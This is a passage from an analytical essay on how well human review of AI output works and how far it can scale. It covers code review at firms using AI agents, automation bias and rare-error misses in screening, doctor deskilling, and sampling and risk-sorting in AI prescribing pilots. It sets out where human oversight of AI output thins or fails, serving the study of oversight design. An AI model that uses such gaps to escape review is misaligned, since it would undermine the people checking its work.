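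The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
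| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| AI reviewed | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before and commented on 1.7 times as many, but the share of changes they reviewed and the share they commented on both fell. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

These totals are approximate because He and colleagues don't give a starting month for the earlier percentages, while the 3.1-fold growth is measured from January–April 2025. But the direction hardly depends on the month. Even if people had reviewed every change at the start, the number they reviewed would have more than doubled. The share of merged changes with human comments peaked at about 48% before the target, and even from that peak, the number with comments would have grown by about a third.

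The totals also fit the records of individual reviewers. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the table implies that the average reviewer commented on about 11% more changes and approved nearly twice as many without comment. In the records, the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

Nobody timed the reviews, so the effect on review hours is uncertain. If a review with comments takes 30 minutes and an approval without comment takes five, hours rose by about 89%. They would have stayed flat only if the average review had become 58% shorter. The company probably used more human review time in total, but far less per change.

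### What reversed changes can and can't show

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If the company had let many more faulty changes through, that share should have risen, because programmers would have had to undo more of them. He and colleagues take the decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up.

Programmers often repair a faulty change with a new one instead of undoing it. The study estimates that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold as AI use increased, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The study can't establish whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or older problems. Programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new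 feature, so they may simply have been busier.

A change also gets reversed only if someone notices the fault. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to understand may cause trouble only when someone has to modify it. The study has no data on outages or on how easy the code is to maintain.

### Do AI reviewers lighten the load?

In April 2026, AI reviewed 84% of the company's changes and people reviewed 68%, so both reviewed at least 52%. AI saved reviewing time on those changes only if it helped people finish sooner. The saving was more certain for the 32% that no person reviewed.

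In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) looked at whether people who use AI for review find it easier to keep up. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the study took place at an unnamed large multinational company. They interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and received 2,590 usable survey responses in July and August 2026, from about 9% of those they contacted.

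Among respondents who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Most respondents had used AI for review and liked it, with 78% saying it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% saying it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't.

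AI review may still save time. Newman and colleagues suggest that reviewers who are already behind are more likely to use AI, which would hide a real benefit. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so there were also few people to compare the users with.

However, AI comments also create work. Among people who had seen them on changes they were reviewing, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid. More than half of those asked said that AI missed important problems at least half the time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

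AI reviewers find real bugs. Yang and colleagues built a test from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, including 1,000 cases from 98 open-source projects. They gave AI reviewers the change that had introduced each bug, without saying that it contained one, and checked whether the bug appeared among the reviewer's five most serious findings. The best model found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for the best model from five months earlier.

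The best AI reviewer in the test found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. Because the bugs were grouped by whether human reviewers had caught them, the test can't show whether people or AI are better overall. It does suggest that they miss different bugs, which is a reason to use both.

AI reviewers did much worse on private code from a large company, where finding a bug more often required understanding the wider program. They also did worse on large code changes. The test didn't measure how many of their other comments were wrong or trivial. In another test, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest AI reviewer found only about a third of known defects, so results depend heavily on the choice of tools and bugs.

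People and AI also tend to comment on different things. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that 43.3% of comments by CodeRabbit's AI reviewer were about faults in how the code worked, which human reviewers rarely raise. People could therefore leave more of the work of finding bugs to AI and concentrate on whether a change is needed and well designed. In the multinational's survey, 71% said their reviewing had already shifted towards such questions.

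Unhelpful comments are still a problem in AI reviews. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. The gap doesn't prove that AI reviews were at fault, because changes that no person chose to review may have been worse to begin with. But in a sample of closed pull requests that only AI had reviewed, most had reviews in which no more than 30% of the comments were useful.

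### Moving work to the author

Developers at the multinational found steps taken before review most helpful. They could pick up to two steps from those they had used or seen. They most often chose having authors check their own changes before submitting them (27%), followed by explaining the purpose of a change (26%) and writing down unwritten knowledge about the program so that both people and AI can use it (19%). Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review.

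More widely used steps had an advantage in this ranking, because respondents couldn't choose one they had never seen. Adjusting for that changes the order slightly. Among respondents who had seen each step, about 72% put authors explaining their purpose in their top two, compared with 66% for authors' own checks and 35% for more people or hours. These are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether the steps saved time.

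An author who checks an agent's code before submitting it is also doing review work, so total review work falls only if the check saves the reviewer more time than it takes the author. That is plausible when the author knows what the change is for and can fix a problem without going back and forth with the reviewer. It is less plausible when the author doesn't understand the code. Among respondents, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

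Teams can also sort changes by risk, so that reviewers focus on those where a mistake would do the most harm. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes a tool at Uber that estimates the risk of each change and flags those that need extra attention from reviewers. The head of CodeRabbit told Kerner that the company releases most of its low-risk changes without human review. An engineer there who releases risky changes without asking for a review has to submit everything to a human reviewer until their record improves.

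Sorting changes by risk works only if a team can recognise the risky ones. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Only 22% said their organisation tracks defects that reach users, which a team would need to do to learn whether the changes it labels low-risk are safe.

### How many agent-written changes go unreviewed?

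*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, all in projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review, a figure that is widely quoted. Another 23% had reviews only from AI, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

The 61% reflects differences between projects more than a different standard for agents' changes. In projects where the data also included changes written by people, 29% of agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's changes. People took part in reviewing about 30% of the changes in each group. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agents' changes had no recorded review. Some of those projects may have only one or two developers, who direct the agents themselves and have nobody else to review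 the changes.

Duma and colleagues counted a change as unreviewed if it had no comments, even though someone may have read and approved it without commenting. Human comments also aren't always reviews. In projects with changes from both agents and people, 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a command to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of human comments on people's changes.

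Human review of agents' changes seems to have become more common since these tools first appeared. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged changes in projects over time. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% towards the rate for people's changes, about 14%.

That comparison depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who gave the agent the task. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems closer to the purpose of code review, which is to have someone else look at the code, but the developer's check is still human review work.

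Some organisations have set rules on human review. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from the Debian operating-system project and the software-security group OWASP require a person to review every change. The company StrongDM instead tells its AI agents that people must not review the code.

### Limits on submissions

Some open-source projects, which depend on volunteer reviewers, have tried to reduce the number of submissions they receive. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay outsiders who found security flaws. They ended this bug bounty in early 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written reports. A bug report doesn't change the code, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

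Paying for valid reports makes this problem worse when reports are cheap to write. Suppose a project pays $500 for a genuine flaw, and one in 50 AI-written reports is right. Each report then earns its sender an average of $10, far more than it costs to generate. If each takes an hour to check, the project spends 50 hours to find one flaw. Ending the payments removes the incentive to send bad reports, but also a reason for skilled researchers to look for flaws.

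According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), projects with rules on AI generally allow contributors to use it if they disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result. These projects have more disclosure and longer review discussions. The rules may therefore give reviewers more information about a change without reducing the time they spend on it.

Companies can also limit what developers submit. At the multinational, 18% of respondents had seen their teams block changes above a certain size or complexity. These limits make each change easier to read, but developers can split a large change into several smaller ones, so total review time may not fall much.

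### Why did other firms review more closely?

The company that doubled its output let more changes through without human review and commented on a smaller share of changes. Chen and Stratton found that reviews at the firms in the Harvard study instead became slower and drew more comments after agents were introduced.

The most likely explanation is the difference in volume. At the Harvard firms, pull requests rose by 36% and review labour by 43%, so reviewers could cover the extra changes. The other company increased its number of reviewers by 50%, but its volume rose by 210%. Its managers had also set a target for merged changes but not for how carefully people reviewed them. A typical firm might make the same compromises if its volume tripled.

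The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because a team can review some changes more closely and others not at all. At the company that doubled its output, changes with human comments also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of them took less than about 63 hours from first edit to completion. This 90th percentile peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The same figure for all merged changes fell in 2026 mainly because more of them had no human comments.

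Other sources show the same combination. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Osmani quotes weaker evidence from Faros AI, a vendor, that median review time rose more than fivefold while the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%.

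Some of the remaining difference may come from how the studies count comments. At the company that doubled its output, AI reviewers wrote about half of all comments, and He and colleagues excluded those. If the Harvard figures include any comments from AI reviewers, part of the increase reflects more AI review rather than closer human attention. Human comments that only give instructions to an agent would also raise the count without closer review.

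The LeadDev survey suggests that most companies do not yet routinely skip human review. In it, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. More respondents said reviews had slowed down (38%) than sped up (25%). But 58% said they understand the purpose of AI-written changes without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

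This survey is weak evidence about how much code people actually read. CodeRabbit paid for it, 52 of the 377 people who started it didn't finish, and respondents described their organisations' habits from memory. At the company that doubled its output, people reviewed 68% of changes and commented on 21%, so an engineer there could truthfully have said that developers still review most of the code.

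## How well do people check work that is usually right?

Review is worth paying for only if the reviewer has a fair chance of catching errors. Studies have found that people often miss faults they would otherwise have found when faults are rare or when they work with software that is usually right. The problem could grow as AI improves, because reviewers will see fewer errors and have more reason to trust the software.

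### When the software marks nothing

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied the second kind in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Twenty British film readers examined mammograms from 60 women, half of whom had cancer, along with printouts of the spots an older program had marked. The researchers deliberately included many of the program's failures. It had marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places in 11 cases and nothing in nine. Another 19 readers then judged the same mammograms without the program's marks.

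| Correct decisions | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 52% | 68% |
| Program marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Program marked only the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Program marked nothing | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women | 90% | 86% |

The gap was widest where the program had marked nothing. All the readers who saw prompts had used the program in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 mammograms included only one or two unmarked cancers. The new set had nine, and nobody warned them. Only ten answered a questionnaire afterwards, and four of those thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

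The lack of marks from the program probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with prompts also did 9 points worse on cancers the program had marked correctly. That could be due to chance, but if it reflects a difference between the groups, the lack of marks accounts for about 16 of the 25 points in the fourth row. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but leaving them out still gives 61% for readers with prompts and 73% for those without.

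In the earlier trial, where the program missed about three in ten cancers instead of two in three, prompts had no significant effect on average accuracy. An average can hide harm in the cases where software fails. *The message matters* describes the same pattern in later experiments, where correct marks reduced misses, but people missed more of the cancers that the software failed to mark than they did with no software.

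People who check current AI output are also more likely to let errors through when fixing them takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions attributed to AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took more work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. In many review jobs, too, it is easier to accept an error than to correct it. A post-editor paid by the word earns nothing extra for rewriting a bad sentence, and a programmer can approve a change faster than they can explain what is wrong with it.

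Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In Redgrave's 2026 test of document review, contract lawyers rejected about a third of the relevant documents, most of which the software had correctly selected. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments in which evaluators rated identical texts lower when they were labeled as AI-written. A reviewer who distrusts everything spends time on false alarms, so trust needs to match the machine's reliability.

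### Rare errors are easier to miss

Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss cancers because they are so rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

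The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six. The radiologists raised somewhat fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20% compared with 27%, though that difference could be due to chance. These results suggest that people who rarely see cancer want stronger evidence before they report it.

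That caution is often sensible, since most odd-looking spots are harmless when cancer is rare. It is a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, for example, a false alarm could not harm a patient. But the researchers could not have run the whole experiment in a working clinic, because everyone would have noticed if half of the mammograms showed cancer.

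Laboratory experiments that change only how often targets appear show the same effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer.

People can also be more likely to miss one kind of error when another kind is more common. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people looked for two kinds of target at once. They missed about 23% of the harder kind when both were equally common, and 37.5% when the easier kind was four times as common. Someone who edits AI-written text might similarly get used to correcting clumsy phrases and overlook the occasional invented fact. This is a guess, because these experiments all used images. A person checking a contract or a code change has to understand it, so different factors may affect which errors they miss.

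### Wandering attention

People who watch for rare signals miss some of them. In the classic psychology experiments, the signals were brief, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is different because an image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so a reader whose attention lapses can look again.

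Lapses in attention still seem to matter in practice. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

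People missed more targets when their minds were wandering. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the additional misses among people who were shown few targets. People whose minds wandered also took longer to decide that a display had no target. A manager who judged care by time per item would therefore have rated some of the least attentive searches as the most thorough.

The participants were looking for letters at home for £12, and a radiologist deciding about a patient may concentrate better. They also reported their own lapses, and might have been more likely to admit to one after struggling with a display. The experiment compared rare targets with common ones, not the start of a shift with its end, so it can't show how long people can review before they need a break. The finding is still relevant to jobs that AI is creating now. Armstrong and Shah warn that some AI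 tools may leave people with the tedious task of reviewing the tools' output.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

People who practise a skill less may become worse at it, and so worse at catching AI's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to mark such growths in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

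In the three months before they began using AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. Allowing for the margin of error, the 6-point fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years of experience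 could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

The fall in detection rates remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. But it was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change, so doctors probably missed mostly less dangerous growths.

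Before the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients on days when the AI was on and 22.4% when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues argue that some randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group also use AI on other days and may do worse without it than they did before they started using it.

A newer trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

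| Patients with a polyp found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Their rate was higher after using AI than before, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, so there is no clear sign that they learned anything lasting from using AI either. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23% after AI, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study.

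Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so detection may drop only while doctors are used to having help, which would be a problem of habit rather than a lasting loss of skill. In a letter published under the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) add that doctors may turn their attention to other parts of the examination when software reliably does one part. In reply, three of the Polish study's researchers called their study hypothesis-generating.

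*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI only in the Polish study. Neither colonoscopy study tested people who learned the job with AI from the start. Such people are more likely to lack the skill because they may never have practised without AI.

### When people and AI do better together

Despite automation bias, a person with AI can do better than either alone. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus AI found more cancers than either two radiologists or AI alone. In an older study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists reread 120 mammograms that screening had passed as normal. Of these, 31 were from women who later turned out to have cancer. The radiologists detected the cancer in 32% of readings without software and 42% with it, but false callbacks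 also rose from 17% to 24%. The software alone had marked the cancer in 52% of cases, but it had also marked the mammograms of 82% of the healthy women, so a person had to sort through its marks.

Combining people and AI works best when they make different mistakes and the person keeps checking independently. Suppose a person and a program each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are unrelated and someone follows up everything either flags, only 9% of errors get through. If the person checks only what the program flags, at least 30% get through. In this example, automation bias would raise the share of missed errors from 9% towards 30% or more.

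### Designs that help reviewers

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer can keep the two judgements separate, and it reduces over-reliance according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. Instructions alone may not be enough. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine each mammogram before looking at the prompts, and they still did worse. It is safer for the software to withhold its answer until the reviewer has recorded a decision, as the alerts in Germany's PRAIM study did. But the reviewer then has to do a full check without help, so this design improves detection without saving much time.

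Explanations from an AI can make people rely on it more, even when it is wrong. But they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the task alone. For example, a link to the contract sentence that supports the AI's claim would probably help a lawyer, who can read it in seconds, while a fluent paragraph of reasoning may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

Employers can also plant known errors so that reviewers see errors more often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this on 102 students who searched displays for a T that appeared only a tenth of the time. For about half of the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 real ones and told the students afterwards where the T had been. The other students got their extra displays in one block, and half of those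 displays had a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the real displays than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

Planted targets helped only if they resembled the real ones. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mainly on the kind researchers planted more often. Anyone who plants errors in AI-written work would therefore need to know what mistakes the AI makes, and update the planted errors when a new model makes different ones. They would also have to remove every planted error before releasing the work.

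Airports already do something similar. Many countries require software that projects images of guns or explosives into the X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. Other remedies have worked less well. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which people still missed rare targets when they had to wait before answering, or when an eye tracker showed them where they had not yet looked. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that paying more for some targets than others can improve detection of rare ones, but that rarity affected performance more than reward did.

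### What it costs to check everything

If a check takes t hours, a fraction e of items contain an error and the reviewer catches a fraction d of those errors, the time spent per error caught is

t/(e × d)

As AI improves, e falls, and the experiments suggest that d may fall too. The table applies this to 1,000 items that take six minutes each, or 100 hours in total, using assumed detection rates.

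| Items with an error | Share caught (d) | Errors caught | Errors missed | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 70% | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 167 |

Better AI still leaves fewer errors in the finished work, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. But if a rule requires a person to look at everything, as American rules do for scans, review hours stay at 100 in every row and each error caught takes far more hours, mostly because errors are rarer. In the second row, reviewers who still caught 80% of errors would need 12.5 hours for each one, not much less than the 14 hours needed at the lower catch rate.

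Improving detection also takes time. Suppose an employer adds 200 items with planted errors, the same proportion as in Becker and colleagues' experiment, and this raises detection in the second row from 70% to 80%. Reviewers would spend 20 more hours to catch one more real error. That is worth paying for if a missed error could kill someone, but probably not if it would only leave a typo in a brochure.

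False alarms add to the review work. If reviewers wrongly question 5% of the sound items in the second row, they raise about 50 false alarms while catching seven real errors, and someone has to resolve each one.

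## How much human checking of AI output can be sustained?

If an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, full review takes about 833 hours a day, or 104 people working eight-hour days. A real firm would need more, because few people review all day. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites research in which software developers wanted to spend only about 7% of their time reviewing code. At that rate, each person would review for about 34 minutes a day, and the firm would need nearly 1,500 people.

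If output doubles every year while the firm keeps its 104 reviewers, they can either check a smaller share of the output at the old pace or check all of it faster.

| Year | Outputs a day | Reviewers needed at five minutes each | Share that 104 people can check | Time per output if they check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 104 | 100% | 5 minutes |
| 1 | 20,000 | 208 | 50% | 2.5 minutes |
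| 2 | 40,000 | 417 | 25% | 75 seconds |
| 3 | 80,000 | 833 | 12.5% | 38 seconds |
| 5 | 320,000 | 3,333 | 3% | 9 seconds |

Faster checking only delays the decline in the share of AI output that reviewers can check. Halving the time per check delays it by one year, and making reviewers ten times as fast delays it by a little over three. Hiring 10% more reviewers every year raises the share they can check in year five from 3% to 5%.

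Some software teams have recently more than doubled their output, though no firm's output will keep doubling forever. Houck reports that code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and that the amount of code in each human-submitted change rose by 106%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer produced about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and reviewers in some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

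### When is a check worth its cost?

A firm that can't check everything has to decide which items to check. Let e be the chance that an item contains an error, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss the error would cause and c the cost of the check. The check is worth paying for if

e × d × L > c

Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs ten minutes per item, so each check costs $10. If 2% of items contain an error, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, and each error costs $500, a check prevents an expected loss of $6 and isn't worth doing. If each error costs $5,000, the same check prevents an expected loss of $60 and is worth doing. Checking breaks even when each error costs about $833.

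This calculation assumes that the firm can always hire another reviewer at $60 an hour. If it can't, checking one item means skipping another, so the firm should rank items by the loss prevented per minute of review. A half-hour check that prevents a $60 loss saves $2 a minute, while a two-minute check that prevents a $10 loss saves $5 a minute. The reviewer should do the two-minute checks first, even though each one prevents a smaller loss.

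How much checking can be sustained also depends on who bears the loss from errors. If an error costs $5,000 but the firm pays only a tenth of that, a $10 check that saves society as a whole $60 on average saves the firm only $6, so the firm skips it. Competition makes skipping checks more tempting.

Contracts can shift losses, as in the case of Doctronic, a company whose AI has renewed prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports, citing an article in JAMA Internal Medicine, that the company's terms cap damages and make patients take claims to individual arbitration. However, the company carries malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah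 is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility.

Firms can also check too much. A hospital that fears a lawsuit may pay for a second opinion that prevents less harm than it costs, just as some doctors order scans mainly to protect themselves. Checking too little seems the more likely mistake when the people harmed are strangers to the firm or can't tell what caused the harm.

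### What a clean sample proves

A firm that can't review everything can still estimate how often its AI is wrong by checking a random sample. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance that 300 random items contain no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Reviewers who find no errors in 300 items can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, if they find no errors in n items, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

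Sampling is the only form of human review that doesn't have to take more hours as output grows. Checking a sample of 300 items at five minutes each takes 25 hours, whether a firm produces 10,000 outputs or 10 million. Lawyers already use sampling to check the documents their software has discarded.

A clean sample can still leave many errors undetected. With 10,000 outputs a day, an error rate just under 1% would mean nearly 100 errors a day, and almost none of them would be in the sample. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, a clean sample of 300 puts the rate below about 1.7% instead of 1%.

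Sampling works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one output in 100,000 does $10 million of damage. That averages $100 per output, so by the earlier rule it would be worth paying $10 to check each one, even if the reviewer catches only 60% of errors. Yet a sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including such an output. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no such error, which would take 25,000 hours.

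Results from a sample also apply only to the system that produced it. Suppose the firm samples ten outputs a day, and an update to the model raises the error rate from 0.5% to 5%. Reviewers would take an average of two days to find the first error after the update, and by then the AI would have produced about 1,000 wrong outputs. Reviewers would also need more than one error to conclude that the error rate had changed.

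A random sample from a finished batch gives a valid estimate of the error rate even if the errors come in groups, but a firm may find it easier to check ten items from each of 30 customers. If the AI gets each customer's items either all right or all wrong, the reviewers have in effect checked 30 items rather than 300, and finding no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 10%. Even a random sample can't detect a fault that hasn't started yet. If new research shows that two common drugs are dangerous together, an AI without that information will make the same mistake for every patient who takes both.

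### Sign-off, sorting and sampling

These arrangements need very different amounts of labour as output grows. The table gives hours per day at five minutes per check.

| Who or what gets checked | 10,000 outputs a day | 80,000 outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 833 | 6,667 |
| The riskiest 10% | 83 | 667 |
| A random 10% | 83 | 667 |
| A random 300 | 25 | 25 |

In American radiology, a radiologist signs off on every scan, and the workforce has had to grow with the number of scans. The price of a scan is high enough to cover this review, and the harm from a missed tumour justifies it. Reviewing every product description this way would make no sense.

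Meta sorts code changes by risk. According to Houck, its RADAR system combines several kinds of automated check, approves some low- and medium-risk changes without human review, and leaves the riskier ones to people. When its developers described it in 2026, it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and added more than 331,000 of them to the company's software. If a person would have spent five minutes on each change added, RADAR saved about 27,600 hours of human review.

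Changes approved by RADAR were reversed about a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents (failures in live software) a fiftieth as often. RADAR approves changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so this is weaker evidence for automated review than it seems. The low incident rate does suggest that RADAR is good at recognising such changes.

Sorting items by risk fails when the system lacks the information that shows an item is risky. Some of the drugs that Doctronic's AI can renew, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, are safe only with regular blood tests. The JAMA Internal Medicine paper found nothing in public documents showing that the AI has access to laboratory results. If it doesn't have access, the paper notes, its rules cannot escalate a renewal on the basis of those results.

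A firm can guard against this by also checking a random sample of the items sorted as safe. In the table, checking the riskiest 10% and a random 300 of the rest would take 108 hours a day at first, about an eighth of the time for full review. The sample would show whether the sorting misses many errors, except where the reviewers and the software lack the same information.

### Oversight that loosens with experience

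Utah's prescribing pilots start with full review and reduce it in stages. One pilot, from the company Nolla Health, began in autumn 2026 and lets an AI issue new prescriptions for acne. According to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the second stage as covering 500 patients. If those 500 don't include the first 100, sampling would start after the 600th patient.

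Even a perfect record would prove little with so few patients. If 100 patients had no harmful mistakes, the true rate could still be almost 3%. With 500 patients, it could still be 0.6%, or about one patient in 170.

For acne, that may be good enough. The AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and the pilot excludes severe cases and pills. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Suppose every disagreement was a mistake by the AI and a wrong cream did $200 of harm. A physician who caught 60% of the mistakes would prevent an average of less than $5 of harm per prescription, so it would not be worth paying $10 to check each one.

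The same approach is harder to justify for Doctronic, whose list of about 190 drugs includes some for heart failure and diabetes. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that the AI works alone, although Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that about 10% of prescriptions go to random review. If a wrong renewal leads to a hospital stay that costs $50,000, a $10 check by a physician who catches 60% of mistakes pays for itself when more than one renewal in 3,000 is wrong. But 1,250 renewals without a mistake would show only that the error rate is below about one in 400, so full review might still be worth the cost.

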